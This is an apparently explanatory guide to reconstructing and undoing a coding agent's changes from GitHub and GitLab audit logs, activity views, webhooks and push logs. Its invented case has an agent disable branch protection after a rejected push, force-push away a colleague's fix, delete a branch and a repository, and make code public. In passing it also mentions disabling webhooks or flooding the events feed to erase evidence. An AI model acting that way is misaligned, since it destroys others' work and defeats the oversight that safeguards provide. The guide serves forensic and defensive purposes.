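# GitHub and GitLab audit logs as a record of what coding agents changed in repositories

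## What a coding agent can change on a hosting platform

GitHub and GitLab host software projects in repositories. A repository usually holds one project and stores its source code and history. The platforms also control who can read or change the code and give developers a place to review one another's work. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by running commands and calling online services, so a developer who asks it to fix a bug may find the finished change already uploaded to the platform.

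An agent with that much access can also delete a branch, overwrite history, loosen a permission or remove a whole repository. Both platforms keep records of such actions. The best known is the audit log, in which each entry shows who did what to which resource and when. GitLab calls an entry an audit event. How fully someone can reconstruct and reverse an agent's work from these records depends a good deal on the kind of change. Understanding some of the changes requires a little knowledge of Git.

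### Commits, refs and pushes

GitHub and GitLab both use Git, a version-control program that saves a project as a chain of commits. Each commit contains a snapshot of all the files, an author, a date, a message and the ID of the previous commit, called its parent. Git hashes all of this to produce the commit's own ID, which is 40 characters long in most repositories. Because the hash includes the parent's ID, changing an old commit changes its ID and the ID of every later commit. "Rewriting history" in Git therefore means making new commits and abandoning the old ones.

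Commit hashes are hard to remember, so Git has refs, which are names that each point to one commit. In the simplest case, as the Git handbook shows, a ref is a small file containing a commit hash. A branch is a ref that points to the latest commit in a line of work, and it moves forward whenever someone commits to it. A tag is a ref that normally stays on the same commit, and projects use tags to mark released versions.

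Developers work in clones, which are copies of the repository on their own machines. They upload their work with a push, which sends any commits the server lacks and requests changes to one or more refs. For each ref, Git's receiving program gives the server's hooks (scripts that run on every push) a line containing the old commit ID, the new commit ID and the name of the ref. The old ID is 40 zeros if the push creates a branch, and the new ID is 40 zeros if it deletes one. Deleting a branch is therefore also a ref change, and it doesn't immediately remove any commits.

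Overwriting a branch is also a ref change. Suppose `main`, the usual name for a project's principal branch, points to commit A, and a push would move it to commit B. If B descends from A, the move is a fast-forward and the branch keeps all its history. If B does not descend from A, the branch loses every commit that led to A and not to B. By default the `git push` command refuses to make such a move. The user can override the refusal with the `--force` option, or with a plus sign in front of the branch name, and the result is a force push:

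```
Before               After a force push to B

X---A   main         X---A   (no branch)
 \                    \
  B                    B     main
```

Commit A is still on the server afterwards, but no branch leads to it. Git's manual warns that `git gc`, a clean-up command, would remove such commits. Deleting a branch also leaves its commits unreachable, unless another ref leads to them. If someone had already merged the branch into `main`, deleting it removes only the branch's name.

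People force-push for harmless reasons too. A developer who amends a commit after pushing it has to force-push to replace the pushed version, which is safe as long as nobody has fetched the earlier version and started building on it. An agent that cleans up commits after pushing them will have an ordinary push rejected in the same way and can force-push instead.

Git's default check does not cover deletions, which Git allows unless the server's configuration or a hook forbids them. A server can also forbid forced updates, even when the developer uses `--force`. On GitHub and GitLab, branch protection rules limit who may push to, force-push or delete a branch. GitHub also offers such rules in a newer form called rulesets.

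### What the platform keeps around Git

The platform stores branch protection outside Git's data, along with many other things that a clone doesn't copy. A mirror clone, the most complete kind, contains a project's files and their revision history, according to GitHub's *Backing up a repository*. GitHub classes issues and pull requests as its own data, so a clone doesn't include them. An issue is a report or a to-do item. A pull request (a merge request on GitLab) is a proposal to merge one branch into another. Its commits are in Git, but its discussion and approvals are stored on the platform. A release consists of a Git tag plus notes and downloadable files that only the platform has.

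The platform also stores settings. For each repository, GitHub's programming interface returns the visibility (such as public or private), the requesting account's permissions, and the state of security features such as secret scanning, which searches code for passwords and keys. A branch protection rule is a separate object that someone can create, edit or delete, and GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* lists a notification for each of those actions. Other settings cover members and their roles, the apps that have access, and deploy keys, which are SSH keys that each give access to a single repository.

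This boundary matters for recovery because Git keeps the old commit, at least for a while, after a ref moves, whereas changing a setting overwrites the old value. No clone contains that value, so it is lost unless the platform recorded it or someone remembers it. GitHub can export part of its data as a migration archive, but it documents no supported way to load the archive back in.

### How an agent reaches the repository

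A coding agent can act on a hosting platform through the git command, the platform's API, or a service in which the platform runs the agent itself. Each route uses a different credential, which largely determines how much damage the agent can do.

Many agents run on the developer's own machine. Copilot CLI, for example, is a command-line agent that can edit files and execute commands. GitHub says it asks permission for every action and stays within the current directory. The directory limit offers little protection against `git push`, because a push changes refs on the server. Git authenticates the push with the developer's credentials on that machine, usually an SSH key or an access token. The platform checks the credential and attributes the push to the developer's account. The git command cannot change anything outside Git's data, so an agent with only an SSH key can overwrite `main` but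 cannot make the repository public.

The programming interface, or API, is a set of web requests that let software do much of what a person can do on the website. An agent can send the requests itself or use the platform's command-line tool, `gh` for GitHub and `glab` for GitLab. On the Git side, GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Git references* describes one request that moves a ref to a new commit ID and another that deletes a ref. The request to move a ref has a `force` field, which is false by default. Setting it to true has the same effect as a force push. GitHub refuses to delete a repository's default branch through the API, but it has no such built-in protection for other branches. On the platform side, GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repositories* describes requests to update a repository's settings and to delete the repository.

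GitHub's fine-grained tokens have separate permissions for different kinds of data, but a single permission for refs, write access to "Contents", covers creating a branch, forcing it to a different commit and deleting it. Some creations and updates also need a second permission, for workflow files. A token that lets an agent deliver ordinary work through the API therefore also lets it destroy work, so branch protection has to block the destructive changes.

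An agent can use several kinds of credential to access the API. A personal access token is a string that a user generates to use in place of a password. A user grants an OAuth app token to an outside application, and a GitHub App has its own installation tokens. An agent that runs inside a workflow, an automated process that the platform starts in response to an event, can also use the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. GitHub issues this token to each job, limits it to that job, and expires it when the job finishes. The other kinds do not expire with the job, so if an agent exposes a personal access token during a task, the token stays valid until its expiry date or until someone revokes it.

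With a hosted agent, the platform supplies both the machine and the credential. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers. It can change only the repository named in the task, and each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. Its credential is much narrower than a developer's. GitHub states that the agent can push to a single branch, either a new one whose name begins with `copilot/` or the branch of a pull request where someone has asked for its help. It cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly, it is subject to the repository's branch protection, and it cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. These are GitHub's claims about its own product, and they cover only the access that GitHub supplies. A customer who connects the agent to an extra tool with a broad token would in effect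 also give it access through the API. GitLab's hosted agents act through a service account, which is a non-human account for software.

### An agent told to tidy up

One invented case will serve for comparing the records. A developer with admin rights over two private repositories asks an agent on their own machine to tidy up. The agent has the developer's SSH key for Git and a personal access token for the API. It does five things:

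| Act | What it changes | Route open to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) turns off protection on `main` | a platform setting | API, with admin rights |
| (b) force-pushes `main` from commit A to commit B | a ref | git command, or API with write access |
| (c) deletes the branch `release-2` | a ref | git command, or API with write access |
| (d) makes the repository public | a platform setting | API, with admin rights |
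| (e) deletes a second repository | refs, commits and settings together | API, with admin rights |

Acts (a) and (b) are related. The agent's first force push failed because the protection on `main` forbade force pushes, so the agent removed that restriction. Commit B combines the recent work on `main` into one commit but drops a colleague's bug fix that A contained. Branch `release-2` held a few commits that nobody had merged elsewhere.

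One request can reverse act (d), but anyone could have cloned the repository in the meantime. Act (e), deleting a repository, is the most drastic. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, only organization owners and repository admins can do this, and deleting a private repository also deletes its forks, the copies that other users have made on the platform. GitHub can restore some deleted repositories within 90 days, but according to its *Restoring a deleted repository*, this does not restore team permissions.

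Copilot cloud agent could not have done any of the five within the limits GitHub describes. The agent in the example acts with a person's full authority. That case is also harder for anyone reading the logs afterwards.

### Five questions for every record

GitHub presents its audit logs as a way to find out what changed, when, and who changed it. The developer's colleagues will want those answers the next morning. To repair the damage, they will also need to know the before-state, meaning the value that a ref or setting had before the change, and whether the lost content still exists.

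The actor is the account that the platform records as having performed an action. When Git receives a push, its receiving program produces a line for each ref with two commit IDs and the ref's name, but nothing that identifies who pushed. Git supports signed pushes, which attach a certificate identifying the owner of the signing key, but the signature is optional. The author's name inside a commit is text supplied by the machine that made the commit, and B's author may not be the person who pushed it. The platform has more information because it checked a credential. In the example, that credential identifies the developer, and nothing in it distinguishes the developer from the agent.

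What changed and when are easier to establish, but commit dates can mislead. A commit's date comes from the machine that made it, so B might be dated last Tuesday even though the push happened today. Only the time of the push shows that (b) came after (a), and without that order the two acts look unrelated.

Whether an agent's session log contains a branch's previous commit ID can depend on whether the agent used `git push` or the API. After a force push, `git push` prints the old and new values of the ref, so the log will probably contain the ID of A. In GitHub's sample API exchange, the response to a forced update gives the ref's name and the commit it now points to, but not the old one, and the response to a deletion is empty. An agent that deletes `release-2` through the API without first looking up the branch may never have had the old commit ID.

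To undo (b) or (c) from the server alone, the colleagues need both commit A's ID and the commit itself. They may find the ID in a log after the server has discarded the commit, or the server may still have the commit when nobody knows its ID. For (a), knowing the before-state is the same as having the content, because the old protection rule is the lost content. For (d), the before-state is the single word "private". For (e), it is an entire repository, which no log entry could contain.

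No single log covers all five. GitHub keeps several audit logs and directs people investigating an incident to them for changed roles, changed visibility and deleted rulesets. For force pushes, it directs them to the activity view, which lists the pushes and branch changes in each repository. Which of these records they can open, and in how much detail, depends partly on their organization's plan.

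## GitHub's log entries for settings, permissions and repository deletion

Three of the agent's five acts appear mainly in GitHub's audit logs: turning off the protection on `main`, making the repository public, and deleting the second repository. The entry for each act includes the account and the time. The developer's colleagues can restore a setting from the log alone only if its entry also includes the previous state, and not all entries do.

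### The three logs

GitHub has three kinds of audit log. An organization is a shared account that owns repositories, and only its owners can open its log. An enterprise is an account that groups organizations, and its administrators can open its log. Each personal account has a security log, which only the account's owner can open.

Admin rights over a repository are not enough to open the organization's log. Suppose both repositories in the example belong to an organization called `example-org`, where the developer, username `dana`, is an ordinary member. Dana's account can delete a repository, but only an owner of the organization can look up the deletion in the log afterwards.

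If the repositories belonged to Dana's personal account instead, the colleagues would depend on Dana's security log, which also covers fewer events. In September 2025, GitHub's list of security log events included visibility changes, repository deletions and ruleset changes. Its only branch protection event concerned the merge queue, a feature that merges approved pull requests in order. Judging by that list, turning off branch protection on a personal repository leaves no entry there.

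The enterprise log covers the enterprise account and its organizations. It includes members' security logs only if the enterprise uses Enterprise Managed Users, under which the enterprise creates and controls its members' accounts.

### What an entry contains

The name of an entry consists of a category and an operation, as GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* explains. The entry for creating a repository, for example, is `repo.create`. In GitHub's list of organization events, nearly every event has the same 22 fields, followed by some that depend on the event. These fields matter most here:

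| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `action` | The name of the entry |
| `actor` | The account that performed the action |
| `user` | The account that the action affected, such as a removed collaborator |
| `repo` or `repository` | The repository, with its owner's name in front |
| `request_id` | An ID for the request that led to the entry |
| `user_agent` | Text that the requesting software sent to identify itself |
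| `created_at` | The time, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| `operation_type` | The kind of operation, such as create, modify or remove |

GitHub's sample value for `created_at` is 1429548104000, which is 16:41:44 UTC on 20 April 2015. Two entries with the same `request_id` should come from the same request, which would help when one API call changes several settings. Other common fields describe the token used for a request and help tell an agent's action from a person's.

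The list names the fields but defines few of them and gives hardly any values. A listed field may also be empty. For example, the list includes `repo` among the fields for a change to the organization's billing email address, which doesn't involve a repository.

Fields that hold old values have no standard name. Depending on the event, the field name may end in `_was` or `_were`, begin with `old_` or `previous_`, or have `old` in the middle, as in `ruleset_old_enforcement`. A script that collects old values from the log has to allow for all of these.

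### Turning off protection on `main`

The agent can carry out act (a) by deleting the whole branch protection rule, which might produce an entry like the one below. In this entry and the later ones, the field names come from GitHub's list, but the values are invented and most of the common fields are omitted.

```json
{
  "action": "protected_branch.destroy",
  "actor": "dana",
  "repo": "example-org/app",
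  "name": "main",
  "operation_type": "remove",
  "created_at": 1791208931000,
  "request_id": "REQ-1",
  "user_agent": "curl/8.7.1",
  "required_deployments_enforcement_level": 0,
  "merge_queue_enforcement_level": 0,
  "create_protected": false
}
```

The colleagues can see from the entry that Dana's account removed the protection on `main` at 14:02:11 UTC on 5 October 2026, but it contains too little about the earlier settings for them to rebuild the rule. The last three fields cover required deployments, the merge queue and, apparently, the creation of branches. No field shows whether the rule forbade force pushes, how many approvals it required or who could bypass it.

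The agent could also have left the rule in place and changed only the part that blocked its push. GitHub logs that change as a separate event, `protected_branch.update_allow_force_pushes_enforcement_level`, which has a field for the level but none for the previous level. If the entry shows that someone enabled force pushes, the colleagues can infer that the rule restricted force pushes before the change.

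The old value can't be inferred from the new one when a setting has more than two possible values. The entry `protected_branch.update_required_approving_review_count` has a single field for the number of approvals. If the agent lowered that number to zero, the entry doesn't show whether the rule used to require one approval or three. The enforcement level for pull request reviews can be 0 (off), 1 (non-admins) or 2 (everyone), so after a change to 0, the old value could have been 1 or 2.

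Changes to the list of people who may bypass the rule are even harder to reverse, because the event for them, `protected_branch.authorized_users_teams`, has no field for the old list or the new one. Among the entries for changed protection settings, only `protected_branch.update_name`, which covers changes to the name pattern that selects the branches, has a field for the old value.

An owner can sometimes find a setting's previous value in an older log entry. If someone raised the number of required approvals to two in August, the August entry shows the value before a change in October. But the organization log goes back only 180 days, so it has no earlier entry for a rule that someone set up a year ago and never changed. Even a recent `protected_branch.create` entry would help little, because it adds only one field, the names of authorized accounts, to those in the deletion entry.

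The `protected_branch` category can also help repair act (b), the force push. When GitHub rejects an update to a protected branch, it can log `protected_branch.rejected_ref_update`, whose fields include `branch`, `before`, `after` and `reasons`. The agent's first force push failed in this way. GitHub does not define `before` and `after` in the list, but they are most likely the ID of the commit the branch pointed to and the ID of the one it would have pointed to after the push. The entry for the failed push would then contain the ID of commit A, which the colleagues need to restore `main`. Its timestamp would also show that the agent removed the protection just after GitHub rejected its push.

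An administrator can sometimes override a branch protection rule when pushing, without changing the rule. GitHub logs this as `protected_branch.policy_override`, with the same `before` and `after` fields. An owner who looks only for changed or deleted rules would miss such a push.

### Rulesets and their history

The log is much more helpful if the organization protects `main` with a ruleset. The entry for an edited ruleset, `repository_ruleset.update`, has fields for the old name and the old enforcement status. For the rules, the conditions and the list of accounts that may bypass them, it has separate fields for what someone added, deleted and updated. If the agent had switched the ruleset off, the entry might include these fields:

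```json
{
  "action": "repository_ruleset.update",
  "actor": "dana",
  "repo": "example-org/app",
  "ruleset_name": "protect-main",
  "ruleset_old_enforcement": "active",
  "ruleset_enforcement": "disabled"
}
```

An owner can reverse this change using only the log entry. If the agent had removed only the rule against force pushes, that rule should appear under `ruleset_rules_deleted`. A changed rule appears under `ruleset_rules_updated`, but it is unclear from GitHub's list whether that field contains the rule's old parameters as well as the new ones.

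When someone deletes a ruleset, the `repository_ruleset.destroy` entry includes the rules, the enforcement status and the bypass list, but not `ruleset_conditions`, which determines the branches that the rules apply to. The `repository_ruleset.create` entry does have that field, so an owner can find the conditions there if someone created the ruleset within the last 180 days and nobody has edited them since.

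GitHub also keeps a separate history for each ruleset. The history shows who changed the ruleset, when, and what changed, according to GitHub's *Need to roll back a change to a ruleset?* (2023), which announced it as a public beta for GitHub Enterprise Cloud. An administrator can compare versions and restore an earlier one without piecing together log entries. GitHub's *Repositories* (2025) announced the general release to GitHub Enterprise administrators, who can use the history on the website or through the API.

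The ruleset history covers 180 days, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*. On GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines, the history includes only changes made after an upgrade to version 3.17.0 or later. An administrator can download a version of the ruleset as a JSON file, but according to a third-party copy of GitHub's page, the file leaves out the bypass list, so the audit log may be a better source for that list.

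GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules* describes a request that returns the history of an enterprise-wide ruleset. The request does not work with GitHub App tokens or fine-grained personal access tokens, so a script that uses it needs another kind of credential.

GitHub's two announcements describe undoing edits to a ruleset, but neither mentions recovering a deleted one. The ruleset history also doesn't cover the older branch protection rules. An organization that still uses those rules can keep its own copy of each one, since it can't rely on the log to supply a copy.

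### Making the repository public

Act (d) produces the most complete entry of the three:

```json
{
  "action": "repo.access",
  "actor": "dana",
  "repo": "example-org/app",
  "previous_visibility": "private",
  "visibility": "public",
  "operation_type": "modify",
  "created_at": 1791209370000,
  "request_id": "REQ-2",
  "user_agent": "curl/8.7.1"
}
```

The colleagues can answer all of their questions about the setting from this entry. Dana's account changed the repository from private to public at 14:09:30 UTC, and the change deleted no content. Setting the repository back to private would produce a second `repo.access` entry, and the time between the two entries would show how long the code was public.

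The colleagues will also want to know who saw the code in that time, but the log mostly does not record this. GitHub does not log page views or repository browsing, so a stranger could have read every file in a browser without leaving an entry. It does log downloads of the source code as a ZIP file, under `repo.download_zip`, but the list does not describe what the `actor` field contains when the person downloading is not signed in. GitHub logs clones as Git events, which it keeps for less time than other events. If the repository contained passwords or keys, replacing them is safer than relying on the absence of log entries.

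### Changes to access, apps and webhooks

An agent could loosen access in less visible ways than making a repository public. It could give a collaborator more rights, give an app access to another repository or change what an automated workflow may do. The table shows how much GitHub lists about the previous state for each kind of change.

| Change | Event | Before-state |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborator gets a different permission | `repo.update_member` | Old permission and old role |
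| Collaborator loses access | `repo.remove_member` | The person, but not their permission |
| Organization member becomes an owner, or the reverse | `org.update_member` | Old role |
| App gains repositories | `integration_installation.repositories_added` | Names of the added repositories |
| App gets different permissions | `integration_installation.version_updated` | None |
| Workflows get different default permissions | `repo.set_default_workflow_permissions` | None |
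| GitHub Actions policy changes | `repo.update_actions_settings` | Old policy |
| Repository gets a different default branch | `repo.update_default_branch` | None |
| Webhook goes on or off | `hook.active_changed` | `active_was` |
| Webhook covers different events | `hook.events_changed` | `events_were` |
| Webhook gets a different configuration | `hook.config_changed` | None for the configuration |

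If an agent lowers a colleague's permission from admin to read, an owner can find the old level in the log entry. The entry for removing a colleague altogether has no field for the permission, so the owner would have to look for an earlier entry or ask the colleague.

For some of these changes, GitHub lists neither the old value nor the new one. One example is the event for workflow permissions, which covers the default rights of the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If an agent extended those rights so that every later workflow could write to the repository, the entry would show only that someone changed the default. The owner would have to open the settings page to find the current value. The event for an app's permissions also omits both values.

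Deploy keys also give access to a repository. GitHub logs the creation of a key as `public_key.create` and its deletion as `public_key.delete`. Both entries include the key's title, its fingerprint and whether it is read-only. An owner can therefore find a key with write access that an agent left behind, if they know to look in the `public_key` category, which also covers ordinary SSH keys.

A webhook is an automatic message that GitHub sends to another server when something happens in a repository or organization. Some customers use webhooks to keep their own record of pushes and settings, so disabling one cuts off a source of evidence. GitHub's sample values for exported logs include an old list of webhook events, `events_were`, which contains pushes, pull requests and issues. The new list, `events`, has no pushes but adds two kinds of comment. If both samples came from the same entry,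 an owner could see that the webhook had stopped reporting pushes and could restore the old list.

The owner could not restore a changed delivery address in the same way. If an agent pointed a webhook at a different server, the `hook.config_changed` entry would include the webhook's ID but not its previous address, because the entry has no field for the old configuration. `hook.destroy` also lacks that field, although it does include the events that the webhook covered.

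### Deleting a repository

Act (e) might leave this entry:

```json
{
  "action": "repo.destroy",
  "actor": "dana",
  "repo": "example-org/old-tools",
  "repo_id": 12345,
  "visibility": "private",
  "operation_type": "remove",
  "request_category": "api",
  "request_method": "delete",
  "created_at": 1791209525000,
  "request_id": "REQ-3",
  "user_agent": "curl/8.7.1"
}
```

The colleagues can tell that Dana's account deleted `old-tools` at 14:12:05 UTC. The two request fields should help them work out whether the deletion came through the API or the website, although GitHub does not list the fields' possible values. The entry records the repository's name, ID and visibility before the deletion, but the list has no fields for its branches, latest commits, members, protection rules or webhooks. The content may still exist if GitHub's restore window is open or someone has kept a clone.

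After restoring a deleted repository, an owner can use earlier entries in the organization log as a checklist for a small part of what is missing. These entries record any recent changes to the repository's members, rulesets or webhooks. Settings that nobody had changed for 180 days would not appear there.

A missing repository may have been renamed or transferred to another account rather than deleted. The `repo.rename` entry has the old name, and the `repo.transfer` entry has fields for the previous owner and the repository's earlier name. An owner should check for these entries before asking GitHub to restore the repository.

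The `repo` category in GitHub's list of audit log events has no event for restoring a repository. The log's search has a filter for restore operations, but the list only includes restorations of other things, such as codespaces, GitHub's online development environments. An owner who wants to document a repository's restoration should therefore keep their own note of who did it and when.

An enterprise can stop its members from deleting or transferring repositories. The log records changes to this policy as `members_can_delete_repos.disable`, `.enable` and `.clear`, where `.clear` means that an enterprise owner removed the policy. None of these entries has a field for the old setting, and because the policy can be on, off or absent, a single entry does not establish what it was before. An unexpected `.enable` entry shortly before a deletion still deserves attention, since it would suggest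 that someone changed the policy to allow the deletion. The agent in the example could not have changed the policy with Dana's repository rights.

### Finding the entries

An owner can find all three acts on the website if they have a rough idea of what to look for. The log doesn't support text search, only filters. This query returns what Dana's account did in the first repository on the day in question:

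```
repo:example-org/app actor:dana created:2026-10-05
```

The `repo` filter needs the organization's name as well as the repository's, and `actor` takes a username, not a real name. The query would not return the deletion of `old-tools`, because that entry belongs to a different repository. Searching for `action:repo.destroy` with the same date would find it. An owner can also search a whole category, such as `action:protected_branch`, or a kind of operation, such as `operation:remove`. The enterprise log accepts the same `actor` and `action` filters, according to GitHub's *Searching the audit log for your enterprise*.

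By default, the organization log displays only the last three months of events. To see how a rule looked before an agent changed it, an owner may need an older entry, which the log displays only if the owner adds a date range.

The lack of text search is most inconvenient when the colleagues want to find the entries that mention a particular commit ID. They would have to ask the owner to export the log as a JSON or CSV file, then search the file on their own machine. GitHub limits an export to 100 MB of compressed data or ten minutes of processing, so in a busy organization the owner may have to narrow the export by date or repository first. The export accepts fewer filters than the search page and doesn't support `operation`.

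## GitHub's records of pushes, force pushes and branch deletions

The agent's other two actions, the force push to `main` and the deletion of `release-2`, changed refs rather than settings. To undo them, the colleagues need to know which commit each branch pointed to beforehand. The audit log's entry for pushes has no field for a commit ID. GitHub keeps the IDs in other records. The most convenient is the activity view, which anyone who can read the repository can open.

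### The `git.push` entry

GitHub logs each clone, fetch and push as a Git event, and the event for a push is `git.push`. In GitHub's list of organization events, this event has the 22 common fields plus `repository_public`, `transport_protocol` and `transport_protocol_name`. The agent pushed over SSH, so acts (b) and (c) might leave the two entries below. The values are again invented, and most of the common fields are omitted.

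```json
[
  {
    "action": "git.push",
    "actor": "dana",
    "repo": "example-org/app",
    "repository_public": false,
    "transport_protocol_name": "ssh",
    "@timestamp": 1791208982000
  },
  {
    "action": "git.push",
    "actor": "dana",
    "repo": "example-org/app",
    "repository_public": false,
    "transport_protocol_name": "ssh",
    "@timestamp": 1791209200000
  }
]
```

The first entry records the force push, at 14:03:02 UTC, and the second records the deletion, at 14:06:40. Apart from the times, they are identical. The list has no field for the branch, the old or new commit ID, or whether the push was forced. If Dana had also pushed a typo fix to another branch that afternoon, its entry would look the same apart from the time.

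The agent could even have carried out both acts with one command:

```
git push origin +main :release-2
```

The plus sign forces the update to `main`, and the colon with nothing before it deletes `release-2`. GitHub does not document whether a push that changes several refs produces one entry or several, so counting entries is not a reliable way to tell how many branches changed.

The entry still helps narrow the search. An owner can find every repository that Dana's account pushed to that afternoon and then check each one in a more detailed record. A push to `app` 51 seconds after someone removed the protection on `main` is worth a closer look. If the agent had pushed over HTTPS with a token, the token fields could also identify the credential. Clone and fetch events may help with the repair, because an account that cloned or fetched the repository shortly before the force push may still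 have a copy of commit A.

Git events don't appear on the audit log's web page. According to the description of `git.push`, an owner can get the entry through the REST API, a JSON or CSV export, or streaming. A note at the top of the same category mentions only the REST API for GitHub Enterprise Cloud. Exports seem to be possible, because the French edition of GitHub's list of enterprise events, *Événements du journal d’audit pour votre entreprise*, includes a separate event for exporting Git events, with fields for the start and end of the period.

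An owner on GitHub Enterprise Cloud can request recent Git events without enabling anything, but GitHub keeps them for only seven days. Customers on the Free and Team plans can't view them. On GitHub Enterprise Server, Git events are available only if an administrator enabled them in the audit log configuration before the push. Even then, searches of the server's audit log don't include them.

### The activity view

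The activity view, which GitHub introduced in 2023, gives the colleagues most of the information missing from `git.push`. GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023) shows how to use it to find a force push on one branch and compare the repository before and after, a case much like act (b).

The activity view lists direct pushes, pull request merges, force pushes, branch creations and branch deletions. It links each activity to its commits and to an authenticated user, according to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. A colleague can open it by clicking "Activity" to the right of the file list, and can filter by branch, user, period and activity type. Filtering for force pushes on `main` should show only act (b) and any earlier force pushes to that branch.

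Each activity has a menu with the command "Compare changes". For act (b), this should show the missing bug fix. The histories of A and B look very different, but if GitHub compares their files directly, the fix will be the only difference.

Filtering by branch deletions across all branches is safer for act (c) than looking for `release-2` in the branch menu, because GitHub does not document whether a deleted branch still appears there.

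The same data is available through the API, where the colleagues can copy the commit IDs instead of picking them out of a web page. With GitHub's command-line tool, the request for act (b) is:

```
gh api "repos/example-org/app/activity?ref=main&activity_type=force_push"
```

The response should include something like this:

```json
{
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "before": "ID-OF-COMMIT-A",
  "after": "ID-OF-COMMIT-B",
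  "activity_type": "force_push",
  "actor": { "login": "dana" },
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T14:03:02Z"
}
```

Docs.rs' *openapi-github 0.1.0* documents a software package that contains GitHub's machine-readable description of its API. The description defines `before` and `after` as the hashes of the commits before and after the activity. The colleagues need the `before` hash to rebuild `main`. For the deletion of `release-2`, `before` should be the hash of the branch's last commit. The definition does not cover `after` when the branch no longer exists, but by Git's own convention it would be 40 zeros.

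The request accepts six activity types: `push`, `force_push`, `branch_creation`, `branch_deletion`, `pr_merge` and `merge_queue_merge`. They appear in *R/repo_pushes.R*, R code that calls this part of the API. The code also allows five periods, from `day` to `year`. A day means the past 24 hours and a week the past 168, according to Glama's *github repos list activities*, a third-party copy of GitHub's parameter descriptions. The request also has an `after` parameter, which is easy to confuse with the `after` field in the response. The parameter is a position in the list of results, not a commit ID, so finding a particular commit requires downloading the activities and searching them.

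It is unclear how far back the activity view reaches. The longest period available in the API is a year, but the web page defaults to "All time", and GitHub states no retention limit. This hardly matters for something done the previous day. The view is worth trying for a branch that went missing two years ago, but an organization that may need records that old should keep its own copy.

The activity view requires no setup, and anyone with read access to the repository can use it. Dana's colleagues could therefore find commit A's ID themselves, but they would need an organization owner to look up who removed the protection.

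GitHub also warns that the activity view is less complete and harder to query than a raw export of the audit log. For a single force push, however, the view does show the branch and both commit IDs, which the `git.push` entry lacks. The warning matters more when an agent has worked in many repositories, because the view covers only one at a time. The colleagues would have to open each repository or script the API request for each one.

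The activity view also has some gaps. The documented activities concern branches, so the view might not show that an agent moved or deleted a tag. Filtering for force pushes will not find every overwritten branch. An agent could delete `release-2` and create a new branch with the same name at a different commit, which has the same effect as a force push but should appear as a deletion and a creation. The view is part of a repository's page, so the colleagues can't open it for `old-tools`, which the agent deleted. GitHub does not say whether restoring a repository also restores its activity history.

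### Push webhooks

An organization can also have a webhook send the details of every push to its own server. For act (c), part of the message might look like this:

```json
{
  "ref": "refs/heads/release-2",
  "before": "LAST-COMMIT-OF-RELEASE-2",
  "after": "0000000000000000000000000000000000000000",
  "forced": false,
  "deleted": true
}
```

In the message for act (b), `forced` would be true, `deleted` would be false, and the two IDs would be those of commits A and B. A program on the server can raise an alarm when either field is true, without comparing commits. It can also save `before` somewhere the agent cannot access.

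GitHub suggests webhooks as a more efficient alternative to repeatedly searching the audit log for certain events. Panther, a company that sells security monitoring software, describes the two as complementary because different events trigger them and they contain different fields. It gives a change to a security setting as an example of an event to look for in the audit log. In Dana's case, an owner would find act (a) in the audit log, and the colleagues would find the commit IDs for (b) and (c) in the webhook messages.

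Someone must have created the webhook, selected push events, and set up a server to store the messages before the agent pushed. A webhook that the colleagues create the next morning will cover only later pushes.

The agent might also use Dana's admin rights over the repository to turn off the repository's webhook, although the audit log should record that change. An organization webhook should be out of the agent's reach, because Dana is only an ordinary member of `example-org`. It would also cover any repository that nobody had set up individually.

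### The events feed

GitHub publishes a feed of recent activity, which other software can read through the API. It includes comments, issues, releases and stars as well as pushes. Two types of event matter here, and GitHub lists these fields for them:

| Event | Main fields | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| `PushEvent` | `ref`, `before`, `head` | Whether it was a force push |
| `DeleteEvent` | `ref`, `ref_type`, `full_ref`, `pusher_type` | Any commit ID |

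For act (b), `before` would be commit A and `head` would be commit B. The colleagues would have to work out for themselves that this was a force push. If someone still has both commits in a clone, Git can check whether B descends from A:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor ID-OF-COMMIT-A ID-OF-COMMIT-B
```

The command succeeds after an ordinary push. After a force push it fails, because A is not among B's ancestors.

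For act (c), the feed would contain the branch name `release-2` but not the branch's last commit. If the last `PushEvent` on that branch before the deletion is still in the feed, the colleagues could look there, since its `head` should be the commit they need. `DeleteEvent` also covers tags, so it may fill one of the gaps in the activity view. Its `pusher_type` field shows whether a user or a deploy key deleted the ref, which could help if an agent had its own deploy key.

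`PushEvent` may not cover every ref change. GitHub defines it as the push of one or more commits to a branch or tag. An agent that force-pushes `main` back to an old commit the server already has sends no new commits, and it is unclear from the definition whether GitHub creates an event in that case.

A request to GitHub's events feed returns at most 300 events from the past 30 days, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*. A repository with 100 events a day would reach that limit in three days, and an agent that posted a few hundred comments could push the record of its own branch deletion out of the feed within an hour. New events can take between 30 seconds and six hours to appear, so a later check is needed before concluding that an event is missing.

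The feed includes events from private repositories, although people often call it the public events feed. Requesting one repository's events requires a token with read permission for the repository's metadata, unless the repository is public. Dana can also list the events of Dana's own account, including private ones, which would quickly show every repository the agent touched. The feed requires no setup, but someone has to read it in time or have saved a copy.

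### The push log on GitHub Enterprise Server

Customers on GitHub Enterprise Server have one more record, the push log. GitHub's *Viewing push logs* lists its contents:

- who initiated the push, and from which IP address
- the branch, and whether it was a force push
- the protocol and the Git client
- the commit IDs before and after the push

In this log, the colleagues could tell (b) from (c) at a glance and would have both old commit IDs. GitHub's documentation does not list the time of the push, but each entry probably includes it, since a log without times would be of little use.

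Only a site administrator, who manages the whole installation, can open the push log. On the website it is under the repository's "Security" tab. The administrator can also connect to the server over SSH and print the log as a file:

```
ghe-spokesctl ssh --primary example-org/app -- cat audit_log
```

According to GitHub's instructions, the push log is a file in the Git repository on the server. Despite its name, the file is separate from the audit log that organization owners search. Deleting the repository may well delete the file too, so a site administrator who suspects an agent of destructive pushes should copy it before anyone deletes or cleans up the repository.

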